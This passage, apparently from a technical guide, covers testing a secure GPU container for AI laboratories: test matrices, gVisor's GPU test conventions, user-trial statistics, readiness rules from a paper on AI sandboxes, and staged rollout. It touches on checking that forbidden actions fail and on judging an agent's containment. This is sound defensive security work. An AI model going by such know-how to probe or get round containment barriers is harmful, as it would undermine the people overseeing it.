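The pickle test uses a file that tries to create an empty folder, so it does no damage if the protection is off. The last row is there because somebody may have switched off a slow barrier to get a good result.

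It would be best to run the tests in the right-hand column in all 12 set-ups, because some holes appear only in certain ones. For example, RDMA traffic bypasses the host's firewall, which a test on one machine wouldn't reveal. These tests check only the routes that somebody thought of, so they don't replace red-teaming like OpenAI's.

### How does a tester know the right result?

A program that finishes may not have worked correctly, as with the silent switch to a slower connection on the two DGX Spark machines. NIST regards knowing the correct result as the most glaring difficulty in this kind of testing. Checking only for crashes is the easiest approach, but it would have missed the slower connection.

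Developers can test a container by running the same harmless job with and without the barriers on the same kind of machine, as Tencent's engineers did with gVisor. They can then compare the model's error after 100 steps, the speed and the log messages. The two errors should be close but may not be identical, because GPU calculations often differ slightly from run to run.

The comparison also keeps developers from blaming the container for failures it didn't cause. In a bug report about gVisor's *nvproxy*, someone described a GPU program that failed with an unknown command. Another participant couldn't reproduce the failure on an A100 in Google's cloud, even after updating the driver, and then found that the program got stuck there without gVisor. The discussion also raised the possibility that a different cloud provider was responsible. A matrix should therefore record where each test ran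 as well as the software versions.

gVisor's own GPU tests show how to handle known failures. In gVisor's *package cuda*, a developer can label a test as compatible everywhere, broken only in gVisor, broken everywhere, or dependent on something such as several GPUs with direct connections between them. When a test fails as predicted, the software compares its logs with the expected failure. A test that should fail because the machine has only one GPU doesn't get a free pass if it fails for some other reason.

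The same package retries unreliable tests up to three times alongside other tests and then three times alone. This saves developers from investigating random faults, but it can hide real ones. If a job fails half the time and the attempts are independent, it will pass at least one of six attempts 98% of the time. A researcher whose training run crashes every other day would not consider the container compatible, so the matrix should show how many attempts each test needed.

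gVisor also publishes a list of applications, with the latest version tested and a status. Claude Code 2.1.220 is "Compatible", for instance, while running Docker inside gVisor is "Partial". The list is a best effort and doesn't guarantee that a compatible application works fully. It covers agents, databases and web servers but no training frameworks, so a laboratory would have to produce that part itself.

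### How many researchers should try it?

Developers need researchers to try the container, because automatic tests won't reveal that an error message is baffling or that the permitted way to do a task takes 14 steps. The trial should use harmless models, since its purpose is to find where people give up or look for a workaround.

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. One randomly chosen user has a probability of 1 − *p* of not meeting it. If the users are independent, the probability that none of *n* users meets it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

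1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A common rule of thumb is to test with five users. If a problem affects 31% of users, the probability that at least one of the five will encounter it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. If it affects 10% of users, the probability is only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Users in the trial | Problem affects 31% | Problem affects 10% | Problem affects 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 65% | 40% |
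| 20 | Over 99% | 88% | 64% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 96% | 79% |

These are the chances of finding one particular problem. If a container has ten unrelated problems that each affect 31% of users, five users will find about eight of them on average, but have only an 18% chance of finding all ten.

The formula assumes that the trial users are a random sample, that their experiences are independent, and that anyone affected by a problem will encounter it during the trial and report it. Laboratory trials can easily violate all three assumptions. Five colleagues who share a training script have roughly the same experience, so they count as little more than one user. An afternoon's trial also won't reveal a problem that appears when a job grows from one machine to eight.

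Choosing test users by the work they do can reveal more faults than adding users. Suppose a firewall rule breaks every job that uses several machines, and 10% of researchers run such jobs. Five researchers chosen at random have a 41% chance of finding the fault. One researcher from that 10% will almost certainly find it if she runs such a job during the trial. Five people from the other 90% will never find it, because they don't run those jobs. A laboratory could start with one or two people from each group in its inventory, fix what they find, then repeat the trial with different people.

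Each participant should bring real work and attempt a few set tasks, such as finding out why a job hangs on eight machines. When someone gets stuck, the observer should ask what they would do next if nobody were watching, and make clear that an honest answer won't get them into trouble. The observer shouldn't help them, because at their own desk this is when they might turn to a workaround, such as using a phone.

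### When is the container ready?

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a rule for combining different kinds of evidence. They use "sandbox" to mean any bounded and monitored test environment, and list 15 properties on which to judge one, including containment, the quality of its records and whether others can repeat a test. To assess a claim, a reviewer grades each property it depends on as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treats a property as absent if the evidence on it is unclear. The claim gets the lowest of those grades.

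For example, an agent may complete many tasks on simulated websites that record everything it does. Those records could be strong evidence that the agent can do such tasks in the sandbox. But nobody has tested its containment with real accounts, so the evidence that it would be safe there is rated "absent".

Under this rule, a container that runs every library perfectly isn't ready if nobody has tested its firewall. An average would hide the missing test, because nine perfect scores and a zero still average 90%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives no probability of safety and that strong grades on every property don't prove the claim is true. They illustrate the rule with worked examples and report no new experiments.

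A laboratory could apply the rule by requiring a container to pass every security test, whatever its other results, and then setting targets for usability. In the table below, "established" means that software teams or builders of secure environments already do something similar. The numerical targets are all proposals, and a laboratory should adjust them to its own work.

| Measure | Possible criterion for release | Status |
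|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Every one fails in every set-up tested | Security checks are established; running them across a whole matrix is a proposal |
| Known incompatibilities | Each has a recorded cause and fails in the expected way | Established in gVisor's GPU tests |
| Real workloads | All the most important ones run, as do those behind 95% of jobs | Testing them is established; the target is a proposal |
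| Speed | At least 90% of normal speed for typical jobs | Measuring it is established; the target is a proposal |
| Task completion | Researchers finish 90% of trial tasks without help | Established measure; proposed target |
| Time lost | Under two hours per person per week after the first week | Established measure; proposed target |
| Exception requests | Fewer than one user in ten needs an exception to a security-critical limit | Proposal |
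| Workarounds found | Each has a known cause and a permitted alternative | Proposal |

Two hours a week for each of 40 researchers adds up to 80 hours, the working time of two people. A laboratory that finds this too expensive can compare it with the cost of fixing whatever wastes the most time.

The last two measures are the hardest to interpret. A month without exception requests could mean that the container suits everyone, or that people have stopped asking and moved their work elsewhere. The laboratory should also track what share of suitable jobs run in the container. If requests fall while that share holds steady, the container is probably getting easier to use. Managers shouldn't reward teams for making few requests, because teams will then make fewer even if the container is no easier to use.

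Small trials can't show that workarounds are rare. If ten users finish a trial without using a workaround, the true rate could still be 26%, because at that rate about one in 20 groups of ten would include nobody who used one.

Developers should record their test results so that others can check them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Security checklist* is a template that ties the results to one exact version of the software. Its four possible results are passed, partially passed, skipped and failed. Without a separate "skipped" result, an untested barrier could be counted as passed.

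### Releasing in stages and testing again

Software engineers commonly release a new version to a few users first. A laboratory might move 5% of jobs to the new container for a week, then 25%, then the rest. The first group should include at least one job of each kind in the inventory, because a random 5% could easily consist of small jobs on one machine.

If something breaks, engineers usually go back to the previous version. For a container, that has to mean the previous container with all its barriers on. If switching off the new firewall is the quickest way to get back to work, somebody will do it. The laboratory also needs a date for closing the old container. Otherwise, people whose jobs fail in the new one may stay in the old one for years, and the security team will have to manage the weaknesses of both.

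A container that passes its tests may fail later even if nobody has changed it. AWS's *Best practices to minimize interruptions during GPU driver upgrades* warns customers of one service that Amazon upgrades GPU drivers over time, and that a different version can change how a model interacts with the GPU. A laboratory that rents machines may not be able to choose when the drivers change.

gVisor's developers have partly automated their response. One test in gVisor's *package cudatest* (2025) checks that gVisor supports every driver version that a given version of the cluster software can use. According to gVisor's *package drivers*, another tool lists the supported drivers in a format that lets developers run the same tests on each of them. A laboratory could run a check of this kind before it accepts an upgrade, when refusing costs little.

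It could also run a very small job every night, such as NVIDIA's vectorAdd, which adds two lists of numbers on a GPU. NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes uses this job to check itself. A failure means something basic is wrong, but communication between GPUs, compilation and profiling could all be broken even if vectorAdd succeeds, so it can't replace the longer tests.

The matrix limits how much the laboratory has to repeat. If a new driver replaces the one in the "New" rows, the laboratory only needs to rerun tests 3, 6, 9 and 12. Those four tests pair the driver with every stack, level of outbound access, GPU, cluster size and kind of storage. If a software stack is replaced, the laboratory needs to repeat three tests. After a change to a security rule, it should retry the forbidden actions in all 12 set-ups, because a new exception for one workload can open a route for another.

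A more capable model also requires new and perhaps harder security tests, even if every library, driver and rule is unchanged. The compatibility results still hold, because the training software will run as it did before.
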